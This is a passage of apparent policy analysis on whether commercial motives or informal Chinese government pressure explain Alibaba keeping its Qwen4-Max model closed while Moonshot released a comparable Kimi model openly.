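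There is direct evidence of a commercial motive at Alibaba. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a disagreement inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about revenue from hosted access. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society's visitors in July that they faced no government pressure to close their models, and called Alibaba's closed models a business decision. But they would have had little reason to admit such pressure to foreigners, and Alibaba's competitors may not know what officials tell Alibaba.

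Informal instructions could differ from one company to another. Alibaba might follow a hint that a smaller company would ignore, because regulators have acted against its business before. In 2020 they halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Officials might also worry more about Qwen than about Kimi because far more people build on Qwen.

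It would be odd for officials to tell Alibaba to withhold Qwen4-Max for security reasons just after letting Moonshot publish a model that matched or beat it on several coding tests. If the final catalogue allows automatic licences for open release and Alibaba still keeps Qwen4-Max closed, it will be hard to blame the export rules. Officials could still have told Alibaba privately to withhold the model, and outsiders might learn of that only from a leak.
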